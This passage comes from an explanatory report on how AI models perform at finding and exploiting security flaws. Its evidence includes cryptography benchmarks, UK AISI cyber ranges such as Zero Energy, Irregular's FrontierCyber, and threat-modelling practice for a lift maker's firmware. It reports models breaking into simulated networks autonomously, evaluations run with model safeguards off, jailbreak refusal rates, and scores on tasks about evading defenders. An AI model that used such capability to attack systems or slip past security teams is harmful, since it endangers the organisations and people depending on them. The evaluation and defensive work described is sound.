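Public results are therefore a poor guide to closed products. A firmware maker may use a chip vendor's private compiler, with its own settings, for a processor that public checkers don't support. An AI reviewer could be right that the source is constant-time and still be wrong about the compiled product. An evaluation that builds the same source with Clang on an ordinary server tests a different program from the one in the device.

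The company therefore has to check the compiled firmware, and check it again whenever the compiler or settings change, even if nobody has edited the source. It may also have to discover the problem itself. PQShield could warn the public libraries it knew had copied Kyber's code, but not a manufacturer that had copied the same function into a closed product.

### How often do models misuse cryptographic tools?

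Most published tests have a model write a short program that uses an existing cryptographic library, then check the program for well-known mistakes such as a password in the source code or an outdated algorithm.

*CIPHER* (Manolov, Gao and colleagues, 2026) used 150 Python tasks, each in three versions: one encouraged a bad practice, one gave no security advice and one asked for good practice. Seven models answered every prompt five times, and between 56.0% and 89.1% of each model's answers contained at least one flaw. Asking for security barely helped. Across all models, 71.7% of answers to the secure prompts were flawed, compared with 74.2% for the neutral ones. The models often avoided the mistake that the prompt mentioned but made another.

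The ranking of the models is odd, however. Qwen2.5 Coder 7B, a small model, did best, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worst. GPT-5.1 Codex produced more flawed answers when the prompt asked for security (73.7%) than when it encouraged bad practice (65.3%). Stronger models may score worse because they write longer programs, in which the grader can find more flaws. The grader was GPT-4o, an old model by now, and it was accurate on about 86% of a sample of 210 answers that the researchers checked. The study is stronger evidence that such flaws are common than it is for the ranking of the models.

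Lu, Spero and colleagues (2026), in *From Retrieved Evidence to Security Outcomes*, used a stricter procedure for Java. They generated 23,760 programs for 12 kinds of security task, checked which ones compiled and used the required library functions, and reviewed all of these valid programs by hand and with a specialised tool. With no security advice, 36.6% of GPT-5.5's valid programs contained a known mistake, compared with 58.5% for Llama-3.3-70B. Neither model made any known mistakes in the digital signature tasks. In six of the 12 kinds of task, every valid Llama program contained at least one known mistake.

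In the Java study, a one-paragraph instruction to write secure code lowered GPT-5.5's rate of flawed programs by 18.9 points, much more than in CIPHER. CIPHER checks for 58 categories of flaw and the Java study for only 13, so a program that avoids one mistake is more likely to be counted as flawed for another in CIPHER.

When Lu and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 descriptions of common mistakes and how to avoid them, they found no mistakes in its 1,016 valid programs. But the descriptions came from the same list they used for grading, so the result shows that a model can follow rules it has been given. This is encouraging for a company that can write down its own rules.

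Both studies probably overstate how often a current coding agent would make these mistakes, because the models wrote each program in one go and GPT-5.5 ran with its reasoning turned off. People make such mistakes too. *An Empirical Security Evaluation of LLM-Generated Cryptographic Rust Code* (2026) cites an older study of 11,748 Android apps in which 88% misused at least one cryptographic function. A whole app has more opportunities for mistakes than a short program, so the percentages aren't directly comparable.

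### Are there tests of constant-time code?

No public benchmark seems to test whether models can write or check code that stays constant-time after compilation. CIPHER includes the early-stopping comparison as a category because a reader can see it in the source. Manolov and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect flaws that can be found only by running the program or measuring its timing.

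Researchers could probably build a benchmark that tests cryptographic code for timing leaks. They would compile each model's answer with several compilers and settings, then run a checker like TIMECOP on every version. A model would get credit only if its code gave the right results and the checker found no leaks in any version. The score would still apply only to the compilers and processors in the test.

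Finding flaws in existing code has had less attention than writing new code. *CryptoScope* (2025) tested six models on 92 examples of faulty cryptographic logic in 11 programming languages. Its system also found nine previously unknown flaws in 20 open-source projects. A company can't tell from this result how many flaws the system missed in those projects.

### Knowing cryptography and breaking ciphers

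A model can get a nearly perfect score on a cryptography exam and still do much worse at practical work. *AICrypto* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on 135 multiple-choice questions, 150 puzzles and 30 proofs. In each puzzle, the model had to find a weakness in a small encryption program and use it to recover a hidden text. OpenAI's o3 answered 97.8% of the questions correctly, better than the best human expert (94.1%). The best model on the puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Pro, solved 56.0%, while experts solved an average of 81.2% of a 100-puzzle subset. These models are well over a year old, so the gap between models and experts is out of date.

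Newer models can break some real cryptographic designs. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) contains 191 tasks, mostly from designs that competed to become US standards. The model gets a design's source code and documentation and must submit a program that breaks the design, for example by recovering a key. The grader reruns the program with fresh random values. Each of the five models tested broke 32 to 42 of the 49 designs with known practical attacks, and 6 to 12 of the other 142 at full strength.

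Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two harder cases. Claude Mythos Preview found an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, that cut the estimated work needed to break its smallest version from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸ steps, a factor of about 67 million. It also sped up the best attack of one type on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, by a factor of 200 to 800. The AES attack is still impractical, and neither result affects any product in use.

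These impressive mathematical achievements don't show that a model can review the code in a lift controller. Someone attacking a cipher has a complete, public design and a precise goal, and can often confirm success with a program. Someone reviewing an implementation first has to work out which rules apply and then notice that the code breaks one. Even if AES were flawless, the controller would still leak its tags through the comparison. A model that has never broken a cipher might spot that flaw immediately.

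Finding coding errors in libraries and finding mathematical flaws in algorithms are overlapping skills. Some of the successful attacks in CryptanalysisBench exploited weaknesses in the code where the written design was vague. Anthropic still treats the errors and the flaws as separate kinds of finding, and a buyer should ask which kind a vendor's results concern.

### What has AI found in open cryptographic libraries?

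Reviews of real libraries are closer to what a company needs. The best-known results concern OpenSSL, which protects a large share of internet traffic. The security company AISLE used its own AI system to find all 12 flaws that OpenSSL announced in its January 2026 security release. Some had been in the code for decades. In a passage quoted by Schneier (2026) in *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL*, AISLE says it found 13 of the 14 OpenSSL flaws entered in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities for 2025. Fort, in *AISLE Discovers 20 OpenSSL Zero-Days in 6 Months*, reports that AISLE also found five of the seven flaws that OpenSSL fixed in April 2026.

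AISLE sells this kind of analysis, but OpenSSL's developers accepted the flaws as real and published them. OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.6* credits two AISLE researchers and a researcher from another company with finding one of the January flaws, a missing check that could let the program write outside its allotted memory. A mistake like that would be a flaw in any C program, so finding it is only weak evidence that a system understands cryptography.

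The Botan flaw is better evidence of that. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-2FETJP49 · randombit/botan* lists it as one of the company's own findings and rates it high severity. One part of the code relied on something that wasn't true of another part. However, the rule it broke is common knowledge among security engineers: a program that trusts a certificate must make sure it is the right one. A model can learn this rule from public sources, but it can't learn a rule that exists only inside one company that way.

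Claude Mythos Preview also found flaws in wolfSSL, a heavily tested library of about two million lines, which led to eight entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. The company was already spending thousands of dollars a month on tests with Claude Opus and other models, and none of them had found these flaws. A clean report from one model therefore does not show that a company's code is free of flaws.

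These accounts show that AI can find serious flaws in mature cryptographic code. None of them includes the number of false alarms or missed flaws, so they can't be used to calculate a success rate.

### Why closed cryptographic code is different

Widely studied public libraries are in most ways the easiest case for an AI reviewer. Models have probably trained on their source code, documentation and years of reports about past flaws. Public standards specify how the software should behave, and a reviewer can compare one library's behaviour with another's. The code usually builds on an ordinary computer, and experienced maintainers can judge whether a report is right.

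In one way, it is harder to find flaws in public libraries such as OpenSSL, because earlier researchers have already found most of the easy ones. An AI system might therefore report more real flaws in a private library than in OpenSSL but still miss those that depend on the company's own rules.

An in-house protocol, the company's own format and rules for messages between its devices, may have no complete specification and no second implementation to compare it with. Suppose the lift company requires controllers to reject any "open doors" command more than two seconds old. Code that accepts commands up to a minute old breaks no general rule of cryptography, so only someone who knows the two-second rule would report it.

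A key store must also control who can use each key. Even if the encryption is correct, a technician's account may be able to use a key that only the factory should have. Whether that is a flaw depends on the company's policy, which may not be in the code. The store must also handle backups, replacement keys and sold or stolen devices, and a review of one function will rarely cover all of these.

Many banks and manufacturers keep their most important keys in a hardware security module, a protected device that uses keys without releasing them. Its firmware is usually closed even to the customer. A reviewer can read the customer's code that sends commands to the module but has to trust the manual about what happens inside. The module may also leak information through its power use, which an agent can't measure without the device and laboratory equipment. An emulator might return correct results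 but have different timing from the real module.

The closest thing to a private test is a set of unreleased expert challenges from the AI security company Irregular. In December 2025, its *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reported large gains on these challenges, in areas that included cryptography. Models had previously solved almost none of the hardest ones. Contamination is unlikely, but the challenges are well-defined exercises rather than code from a product. They don't include an in-house protocol with an incomplete specification, or a compiler that only one manufacturer uses.

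## What do cyber ranges and exploit benchmarks say about real systems?

Cyber ranges and exploit benchmarks show that the strongest models of late 2026 can break into some well-protected systems without human help. They are a poor guide to how likely a model is to break into a particular company's systems, because they leave out some of a real company's defences and some of its weaknesses.

### From puzzles to a 32-step attack

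AISI, the UK institute behind Zero Energy, began by adapting public capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model looks for a weakness in a small system and retrieves hidden text. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) describes these challenges as unrealistic and too simple, with little to represent defenders' monitoring. No model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025, but a year later Claude Mythos Preview solved them 73% of the time.

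AISI then built The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that it estimates would take a person about 20 hours. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the steps form nine milestones. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. AISI later tested a newer checkpoint (a version of the model saved later in its development), which finished in 6 of 10 attempts.

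Ten attempts are too few for a precise comparison. If the two versions were equally good, a difference this large would still turn up more than a third of the time.

Long attacks also make the finishing rate very sensitive to small improvements. Suppose that every step has the same chance *p* of success and that one failure ends the run:

$$P(\text{finish}) = p^{32}$$

A finishing rate of 30% then corresponds to a success rate of 96.3% per step, and a finishing rate of 60% to 98.4%, so an increase of about two percentage points per step doubles the finishing rate. On an attack with 100 such steps, the same two versions would finish about 2% and 20% of the time. These numbers are only illustrative, because real steps vary in difficulty and an agent can retry some of them. But they suggest that a finishing rate on one range shouldn't be applied to a longer or shorter attack.

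The Last Ones has no active defenders and few defensive tools, and it doesn't penalize a model for actions that would set off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

### Where did models get stuck in Cooling Tower?

AISI's Cooling Tower range may be more relevant to a manufacturer. It simulates an attack on an industrial control system, the computers that run physical machinery. The first version of Mythos Preview never completed the range, but AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the ordinary IT sections.

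The newer checkpoint completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. A manufacturer that took the first result as evidence that its machinery was out of reach would have been relying on the office computers in front of the machinery to keep attackers out. A model can score higher on an industrial range just by getting better at attacking office computers. Evaluators could measure its skill with industrial equipment separately by starting some runs at the edge of the industrial section.

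Even the later successes were in what AISI calls small, undefended networks. A simulated control system may also lack the real hardware's undocumented behaviour, which is the same problem evaluators have with emulated firmware.

### Zero Energy

According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy. AISI spent five months building the range with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The network has separate sections for corporate, management and research systems. Internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and the computers run automatic protection.

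The designers of AISI's earlier ranges planted a route for the models to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) says that the Zero Energy range has no planted route, so a model must find one that the designers didn't put there.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra had a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

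GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, so its true success rate on this network is unlikely to be below about 74%. But every run used the same network, so the result is only one data point for estimating what share of hardened networks the model could break into.

The models formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI hadn't seen models do this in its earlier ranges. This ability matters for closed code because a model that can only repeat published techniques would be much less useful on a system that nobody has written about.

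However, Zero Energy is a network of Windows computers. Windows source code is closed, but its manuals, forum answers and decades of security research are public, and models have probably trained on much of this material. A lift company's office network may well resemble Zero Energy, but its lift controllers, which use an in-house message format, don't.

### Which way do the differences from a real company push the result?

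Help Net Security lists most of the following differences from AISI's technical report. The likely effects are inferences from how each one works.

| Zero Energy | Likely effect on the success rate |
|---|---|
| No security team to notice and respond | Too high for companies with a good team |
| Credential Guard, a Windows protection for stored logins, switched off | Too high for companies that use it |
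| Security updates from before September 2026 | Slightly too high for companies that update promptly |
| Setup error gave models access to internal systems | Too high for an attacker starting outside |
| Model safeguards switched off | Too high for users of the public model |
| No legacy systems | Too low for companies that have them |
| No real users | Too low, since people make mistakes |
| No internet access for the model | Too low, since a real attacker could look things up |
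| No cloud services | Unclear |

The missing security team is probably the most important difference, but its effect depends heavily on the organisation. In August 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA reported on two simultaneous exercises in which its red team attacked organisations, with permission, to test their defences. IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026) describes the results at a government services body and a water company. Staff at one disconnected the affected machines within 2 to 20 minutes, while at the other, thousands of false alarms buried the real ones and nobody responded.

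A range without defenders was fairly realistic for the second organisation. The red team reached the most sensitive systems at both organisations, so even a quick early response didn't stop it. These attackers were people, and two organisations are too few to estimate how much a good team of defenders helps against an AI agent.

AISI switched off Credential Guard because it worked badly on virtual machines running inside other virtual machines, a problem that a company with ordinary computers wouldn't have. The missing updates would matter only if the models' attack routes depended on flaws that those updates had fixed. Many companies are also months behind on updates, so for them the range may have been fairly realistic.

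The setup error was a router fault that let the models reach protected internal services without first taking over one of the outside machines. Skipping that stage hardly matters for a company worried about a dishonest employee or a stolen laptop, because those attacks start with internal access. Mathur reports that AISI will improve the network isolation in the next version and test models starting from both outside and inside the network.

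Leaving out cloud services could make a cyber range either easier or harder to attack than a real system. AISI notes that a network entirely on a company's own premises is now unusual. Cloud providers employ large security teams, but every cloud service also adds accounts and settings that a customer can get wrong. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes AISI's defensive use of models to look for such errors in its own live research platform.

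OpenAI tested its models with jailbreaks, which are attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests for cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker would need the model's help for many hours, so these refusals probably make the public version much harder to misuse. They don't protect against someone who obtains an equally capable model without safeguards.

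Nobody has measured the size of these effects, so the score can't be corrected for them. AISI could estimate some of them by changing one condition at a time. If a model succeeds every time, though, a small change might make the attack slower and more expensive without causing any failures, so time and cost would be more informative than the success rate.

Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, says in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* that the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, and aren't evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. But he notes that the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones.

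### Testing on real phones and software

Irregular, the company with the unreleased expert challenges, tests models on real products, so it doesn't have to build a realistic network. *FrontierCyber* describes the company's benchmark, which includes databases, online services, software libraries, routers and physical phones. Irregular plants no flaws in these products and doesn't tell the model where to look.

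Each challenge specifies an environment, an objective and a configuration. The environment is the product under test, with its exact version and settings. The objective is the result the model must achieve, such as reading a protected file. The grader confirms success with a hidden string that only a successful attack would reveal. The configuration sets the model's starting access, tools, information and budget. In one challenge, the environment is a phone and the model starts inside an app with no special permissions. Every model starts under the same conditions but can choose its own method of attack.

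A small change to the environment, such as installing one app or changing one setting, may open or close a route of attack. A result on a phone with its standard apps may therefore not apply to the same phone with a company's software on it.

Irregular gives separate credit for partial progress, such as finding a real flaw but failing to reach the objective. It detects this progress by placing markers in the environment. For example, a web browser on a phone shouldn't be able to find out which other apps are installed, so Irregular installs an app with a unique name. If that name appears in the model's reasoning during a browser challenge, the model has probably found a way past the browser's limits.

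Nobody knows in advance how hard a challenge is when it has no planted flaw. Irregular predicts the difficulty from features such as the programming language, the system's complexity and protections, and how thoroughly other researchers have examined it. It sorts the challenges into four bands (Easy, Medium, Hard and Elite), then compares the predictions with models' results.

The difficulty also changes over time. A manufacturer may fix a flaw, or somebody may publish it, and the task then tests whether a model can use known information rather than whether it can discover the flaw. Irregular records dated snapshots of the whole benchmark and compares only models that it runs on the same snapshot at the same time. It wouldn't compare a June run of one model with a September run of another, even on an identical snapshot, because the second model could have used information published in between.

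FrontierCyber resembles an attack on a real product more closely than a simulated network does, but its test conditions still differ from real ones in some ways. In one challenge, GPT-6 Astra found a flaw in a common browser's JavaScript engine, the part that runs code from websites. Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox, which normally contains such attacks, so the flaw would not have been enough to take over the browser under ordinary settings.

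### One model on three kinds of test

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results for the same two models on FrontierCyber, Atomic Challenges (small, well-defined tasks) and CyScenarioBench (ten long attack scenarios).

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol (%) | GPT-6 Astra (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic, network attacks | 94 | 100 |
| Atomic, vulnerability research | 85 | 100 |
| Atomic, evasion | 51 | 52 |
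| CyScenarioBench | 27 | 59 |
| FrontierCyber | 15 | 38 |

GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the vulnerability tasks but solved only 86 of the 226 FrontierCyber challenges (38%), which use real products. The same evaluator ran both tests, so the 62-point difference doesn't come from comparing two laboratories. It also doesn't measure how well the model's skills transfer to real products, because the tasks are of different kinds and nobody matched them for difficulty. Each vulnerability task has a solution that the model can find, but a FrontierCyber challenge may have none. If 50 of the 226 challenges were impossible, for instance, GPT-6 Astra would have solved 49% of the rest.

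The 86 successes also combine challenges on current software, where the model may have to discover a new flaw, with challenges on older versions whose flaws are already public. The overall score of 38% could therefore overstate how well the model does on a product whose flaws nobody has published.

Small tasks also hid most of the difference between the models. GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 15 points below GPT-6 Astra on vulnerability research, but Astra solved two and a half times as many FrontierCyber challenges. When both models are close to the top of a scale, a large difference in ability can separate their scores by only a few points.

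The evasion results are particularly relevant to Zero Energy, which had no security team to evade. GPT-6 Astra averaged 52% on the evasion tasks, almost the same as its predecessor, though it improved on everything else. It solved 20 of the 22 Atomic Challenges at least once. The two it never solved must both have been about evasion, because it averaged 100% in the other two categories. There were few evasion tasks, but the results are a reason to doubt that success on an undefended range carries over to a closely watched network.

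The predicted difficulty bands were a rough guide. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the Easy challenges, 30% of the Medium ones and 39% of the Hard ones. The 9-point rise from Medium to Hard could be chance, since the margin of error would be about 12 points even if those two bands made up the whole suite in equal parts. But GPT-5.6 Sol's scores also rose slightly with predicted difficulty, from 14% to 15% to 17%. Perhaps some features that make a system hard for people, such as a large amount of code to read, are less of an obstacle for a model.

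Neither model solved an Elite challenge, and Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra's abilities didn't extend to fully hardened targets. That seems to conflict with OpenAI's decision to give the model its "Critical" cyber rating. Under OpenAI's definition, a model qualifies if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets. AISI thinks its Zero Energy results support the rating. Irregular's conclusion and the rating are compatible if "hardened" covers a wide range, with a well-run company network somewhere in the middle and Irregular's Elite targets at the top. A manufacturer would need to know which of the two its own product resembles, and can't tell that from the word "hardened" alone.

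### Does it matter whether a model can run the product?

For many closed products, an outsider can't read the source code but can buy the device and run it. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that, in tests by the security company XBOW, Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Claude Opus 4.6 when it could run the software but not read the source code, and 55% fewer when it could do both.

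Source code therefore helped, but access to a running system often mattered more. Even on tests where the flaw was entirely in the code, the model did worse without the running system than without the source. XBOW points out that many flaws come from settings or from how individually secure parts work together, and these may not be visible in the code.

This suggests that a router anyone can buy is more exposed than a lift controller that runs only with its motors and sensors attached, even if both have secret source code. It also fits the experience of firmware researchers, who had trouble confirming flaws in software they couldn't run. But XBOW's tests included web applications and part of a browser, so they are weaker evidence about binary-only targets such as industrial firmware.

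### Known flaws and fresh ones

Exploit benchmarks usually use publicly known flaws so that evaluators know a solution exists. CyberGym, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, introduced in 2025, contains 1,507 known flaws from 188 open-source projects. An agent gets a description of a flaw and the code from before the fix, and has to produce an input that triggers the flaw. The best agent in the first version of the study succeeded on 11.9% of the tasks. In April 2026, Anthropic reported 83.1% for Claude Mythos Preview.

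Most of that rise must reflect real improvement, since models have also become much better at finding previously unknown flaws. But newer models have had more opportunity to train on the fixes and on public discussion of them. CyberGym also gives the agent a description of each flaw, which leaves out most of the work of finding it.

ExploitBench results indicate more directly how much the age of the flaws matters. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the original benchmark. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 39.0% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, and 42.4% on another benchmark, ExploitGym.

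Contamination could explain much of the 61-point drop, because a model is less likely to have seen a recent flaw in training. The newer flaws may also be harder to exploit, since developers add protections over time and the rebuilt version was meant to challenge models for which the original had become too easy. One way to separate these explanations would be to test a model whose training ended before any flaw in either version became public. If it did equally well on both versions, difficulty would be an unlikely explanation for GPT-6 Astra's drop.

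For unpublished flaws in a closed product, 39% is a more relevant starting point than 100%. It may still be too high, since somebody has already found the flaws in a benchmark. The 100% figure is relevant to a company that leaves old versions of common software running for months, which exposes it to the kind of flaw that models handle best. Haigh's advice to fix flaws within hours rather than days makes sense for such a company, even if the rest of its code is secret.

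### Is it worse to overstate or to understate what models can do?

Evaluators have recently underestimated models' cyber abilities more often than they have overestimated them. AISI wrongly predicted that Zero Energy would remain unsolved through 2026. In November 2025, it estimated that models' cyber abilities were doubling every eight months. It shortened the estimate to 4.7 months in February 2026, but Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend too.

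Some of the understatement comes from testing a different model from the one people end up using. Epoch AI points to the two versions of Mythos Preview as one reason some people thought reports of its abilities were exaggerated. The stronger version was about seven months ahead of Epoch AI's trend for cyber abilities. Limiting how much text a model can read and write also understates its abilities. On The Last Ones, models were still making progress when they reached AISI's limit of 100 million tokens (fragments of text).

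AISI therefore describes its Zero Energy results as "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). This is consistent with Haigh's warning. The models could do better on the same network with a better harness, a larger budget or human guidance, but they could do worse against a real company, which may have defenders and protections that the range lacked.

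Which error costs more depends on the decision. An attacker can often try again, so a modest success rate can be enough. At 30% per run, the rate of the first Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, ten independent runs would succeed at least once with a probability of

$$1 - (1 - 0.3)^{10} \approx 97\%$$

If the first failed attempt alerted a security team that then blocked every route, the probability of success would stay at 30%. Whether defenders notice a failed attack can therefore matter more than whether the model's success rate is 30% or 60%, but the ranges so far haven't tested detection.

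A company planning its defences should assume that attackers' models perform better than the published results, because preparing too little could do far more harm than preparing too much. The same assumption would be a mistake when the company chooses a model to check its own controllers, because overestimating the model would mean shipping flaws that it missed. A perfect score for breaking into a Windows network is weak evidence that a model would find flaws in controllers.

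## What does expert threat modelling add?

Before a lift company can test whether a model finds flaws in its controllers, someone has to define what counts as a flaw. Experts do this by writing a threat model, a statement of what the company is protecting, who might attack it, what access they would have, and which properties must hold. Giving a model these properties can help it a great deal. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* reports an experiment in which a model found 11 of 21 known bugs from the source code alone, and 20 when it was also given the property that each bug violated. An expert can't know in advance which properties the code violates, so the benefit on a new product is probably smaller.

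### From a list of assets to a test

When the lift company updates its controllers, for example, engineers build a new version of the firmware, called an image, and sign it with a secret key. A technician downloads the image to a laptop and plugs the laptop into the lift. The controller checks the signature before it runs the image.

The experts start by listing what needs protection, including the passengers, the signing key and the lift's ability to keep running. Then they draw the system and mark its trust boundaries, the places where data passes from a part that someone else might control to a part that has to behave correctly. One is between the laptop and the controller, and there may be another inside the controller, between the chip that handles the network and the processor that moves the lift.

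Next, the experts name the attackers and what each can access. A thief might have a technician's laptop, and a stranger might have taken over the download server, but neither has the signing key. The company may leave out anyone who can open the control cabinet, because that person could sabotage the lift without touching the firmware. That is a decision about acceptable risk, which an AI model can't infer from the source code.

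The experts can now state the properties that must hold, such as "no unsigned or older image may run". The rule about older images is easy to forget, but it matters because an old image still has a valid signature, even if it contains a flaw the company has since fixed. Finally, the experts rank the risks by how much harm each could do and how easily someone could cause it, and turn the most important properties into tests.

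STRIDE, a checklist that Microsoft engineers devised in 1999, helps experts avoid missing whole types of threat. Its name comes from the initials of six categories:

| Category | A question about the firmware update |
|---|---|
| Spoofing | Can someone pose as the company's download server? |
| Tampering | Can an image change after the controller has checked it? |
| Repudiation | Can a technician install an image and later deny it? |
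| Information disclosure | Can someone read the signing key? |
| Denial of service | Can a failed update put the lift out of service? |
| Elevation of privilege | Can a technician approve an image that only the factory should approve? |

Industry standards add more structure. ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity standard for road vehicles, calls the procedure "threat analysis and risk assessment" (TARA). Engineers rate the possible harm to safety, finances, operation and privacy, and how feasible each attack is, for example from the time, expertise and inside knowledge it would take. Under IEC 62443, a family of standards for industrial control systems, engineers group equipment with similar security needs into zones and protect the connections between them. They give each zone a target security level from 1 (protection against accidental misuse) to 4 (protection against attackers with specialist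 skills and extensive resources).

Many existing feasibility ratings may be out of date. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025), which adapts ISO/SAE 21434 to AI assistants, gives an attack 3 points for feasibility if the attacker needs only public information, and 0 if the attacker needs the product's implementation. On a scale like this, keeping source code secret makes a product look safer. Forescout's cheap searches of compiled software suggest that secrecy should now lower feasibility ratings by less. A rating that assumes an attacker must hire a firmware specialist should also be reviewed if a model can do part of the specialist's work.

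### Which attacker is the score about?

Evaluators also use "threat model" to mean the attacker and target that a score should help assess. Yan's *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals* suggests giving partial credit at four levels: finding a flaw, triggering it, using it to run unauthorised code, and achieving an attacker's goal such as stealing data. A manufacturer choosing a model to review its code cares mostly about the lower levels, while one worried about criminals cares more about the top level. Zero Energy's objective of controlling the research systems belongs at the top level.

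The attacker's skill matters too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, and the higher one if it could replace rare experts. The lift company could make the same distinction. A test in which an experienced engineer guides the model helps estimate what a well-funded competitor could do, but it would overstate what a thief with a stolen laptop could do.

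### Three tests from one rule

The rule that no unsigned or older image may run can produce several tasks that a public benchmark would be unlikely to contain.

One is a coding task in which the agent has to change the update program so that an interrupted update can resume. A fail-to-pass test checks that it does, which is roughly all a public benchmark would test for. The company adds tests that cut the simulated power at 200 different moments, restart the controller and check that the image it runs is signed and recent enough.

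To write those tests, the company has to decide what "older" means. Controllers often keep the previous image in case the new one won't start. If the controller bans version 11 as soon as it has stored version 12, and version 12 won't start, the lift has no image it is allowed to run. If it never bans version 11, anyone can go back to it. A sensible compromise is to ban version 11 once version 12 has started and passed its self-test. An agent that has only the one-sentence rule might choose any of these.

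In another task, technicians ask for a menu option to reinstall any earlier version so that they can diagnose faults, which conflicts with the rule. A good agent would point out the conflict or require the factory's approval for each exception. The company can test automatically that a controller on version 12 still refuses a signed copy of version 9 without that approval, but a person has to judge the agent's explanation. Benchmarks like SWE-bench select requests that developers accepted and fulfilled, so they rarely test whether an agent objects when it should.

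In the third task, an agent reviews the same code on two circuit boards, with the hardware manual for each. The code checks an image in memory and then runs it. On one board, only the main processor can write to that memory, so the code is safe. On the other, the network chip can write there too, so the image might change after the check. The agent scores only if it judges both boards correctly, so it gets no credit for calling both unsafe.

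Something similar has happened in a real product, Caliptra, an open-source security component that chipmakers build into their processors to check firmware. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-11835 Detail* (2026), a flaw in some versions allowed firmware to change between verification and loading, while Caliptra kept reporting the image it had verified. Caliptra's developers gave the flaw a medium severity score of 5.6 out of 10. To exploit it, an attacker first had to control the firmware of a neighbouring processor, so a company that has decided to trust that processor might not count this as a flaw.

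### How much do stated rules help?

Marius Fleischer and three colleagues at Anthropic tested this on logic bugs. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines these as behaviour that conflicts with a program's implicit rules, or invariants. For example, an image reader might show the wrong colours for a valid file. Automatic tools that look for crashes miss this bug because the program doesn't crash.

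The 21 bugs became public between 2016 and 2026. Nine were in the database SQLite, eight in the image library image-png, and four in the compression tools zstd and Brotli. Claude Mythos 5 got the code from before each fix and had to submit an input that exposed the bug. An input counted if the versions before and after the fix gave different results on it. The researchers ran each method three times per bug, with and without a statement of the broken invariant.

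The comparison covered four methods. In agentic code review, the model reads the code, identifies possible bugs and tests them. In an informal correctness proof, the model attempts a step-by-step argument that the code is correct and looks for steps that fail. Fuzzing runs the program on huge numbers of generated inputs. Symbolic execution treats the input as an unknown and calculates which values would lead to a particular result.

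| Method | Bugs found from source alone | With the invariant |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic code review | 11 | 20 |
| Informal correctness proofs | 8 | 21 |
| Fuzzing with a model's help | 0 | 1 |
| Symbolic execution led by a model | 0 | 2 |

With the invariants, the model spotted 13 bugs while reading the source, but the symbolic execution engine confirmed only two of them.

The improvement in code review is unlikely to be due to chance. The model found at least nine bugs only when it had the invariant, and at most one only when it didn't. Memorisation doesn't explain the improvement either, because both conditions used the same model. If anything, memorised bugs would have raised the score from source code alone and made the invariants look less useful.

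Memorisation is a bigger problem for comparisons between models. Code review from source alone found one bug with Claude Sonnet 4.5, five with Opus 4.5 and 15 with Mythos 5.2. The researchers also tested each model's recall of the bugs without showing it any code. Opus 5 and later models recalled eight to ten of the ten bugs published by the end of 2024, but at most one of the 11 published afterwards. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 recalled none. Sonnet 5 reported recalling three, but it reported recalling invented bugs about as often.

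Mythos 5.2 found five of the nine bugs that no model recognised and ten of the other 12. Its memory may have helped with those 12, but they may also simply be easier to find, since Opus 4.5, which remembered none of the bugs, found four of them and only one of the nine. Mythos 5.2's results on the nine still show real progress, because Sonnet 4.5 found none of them.

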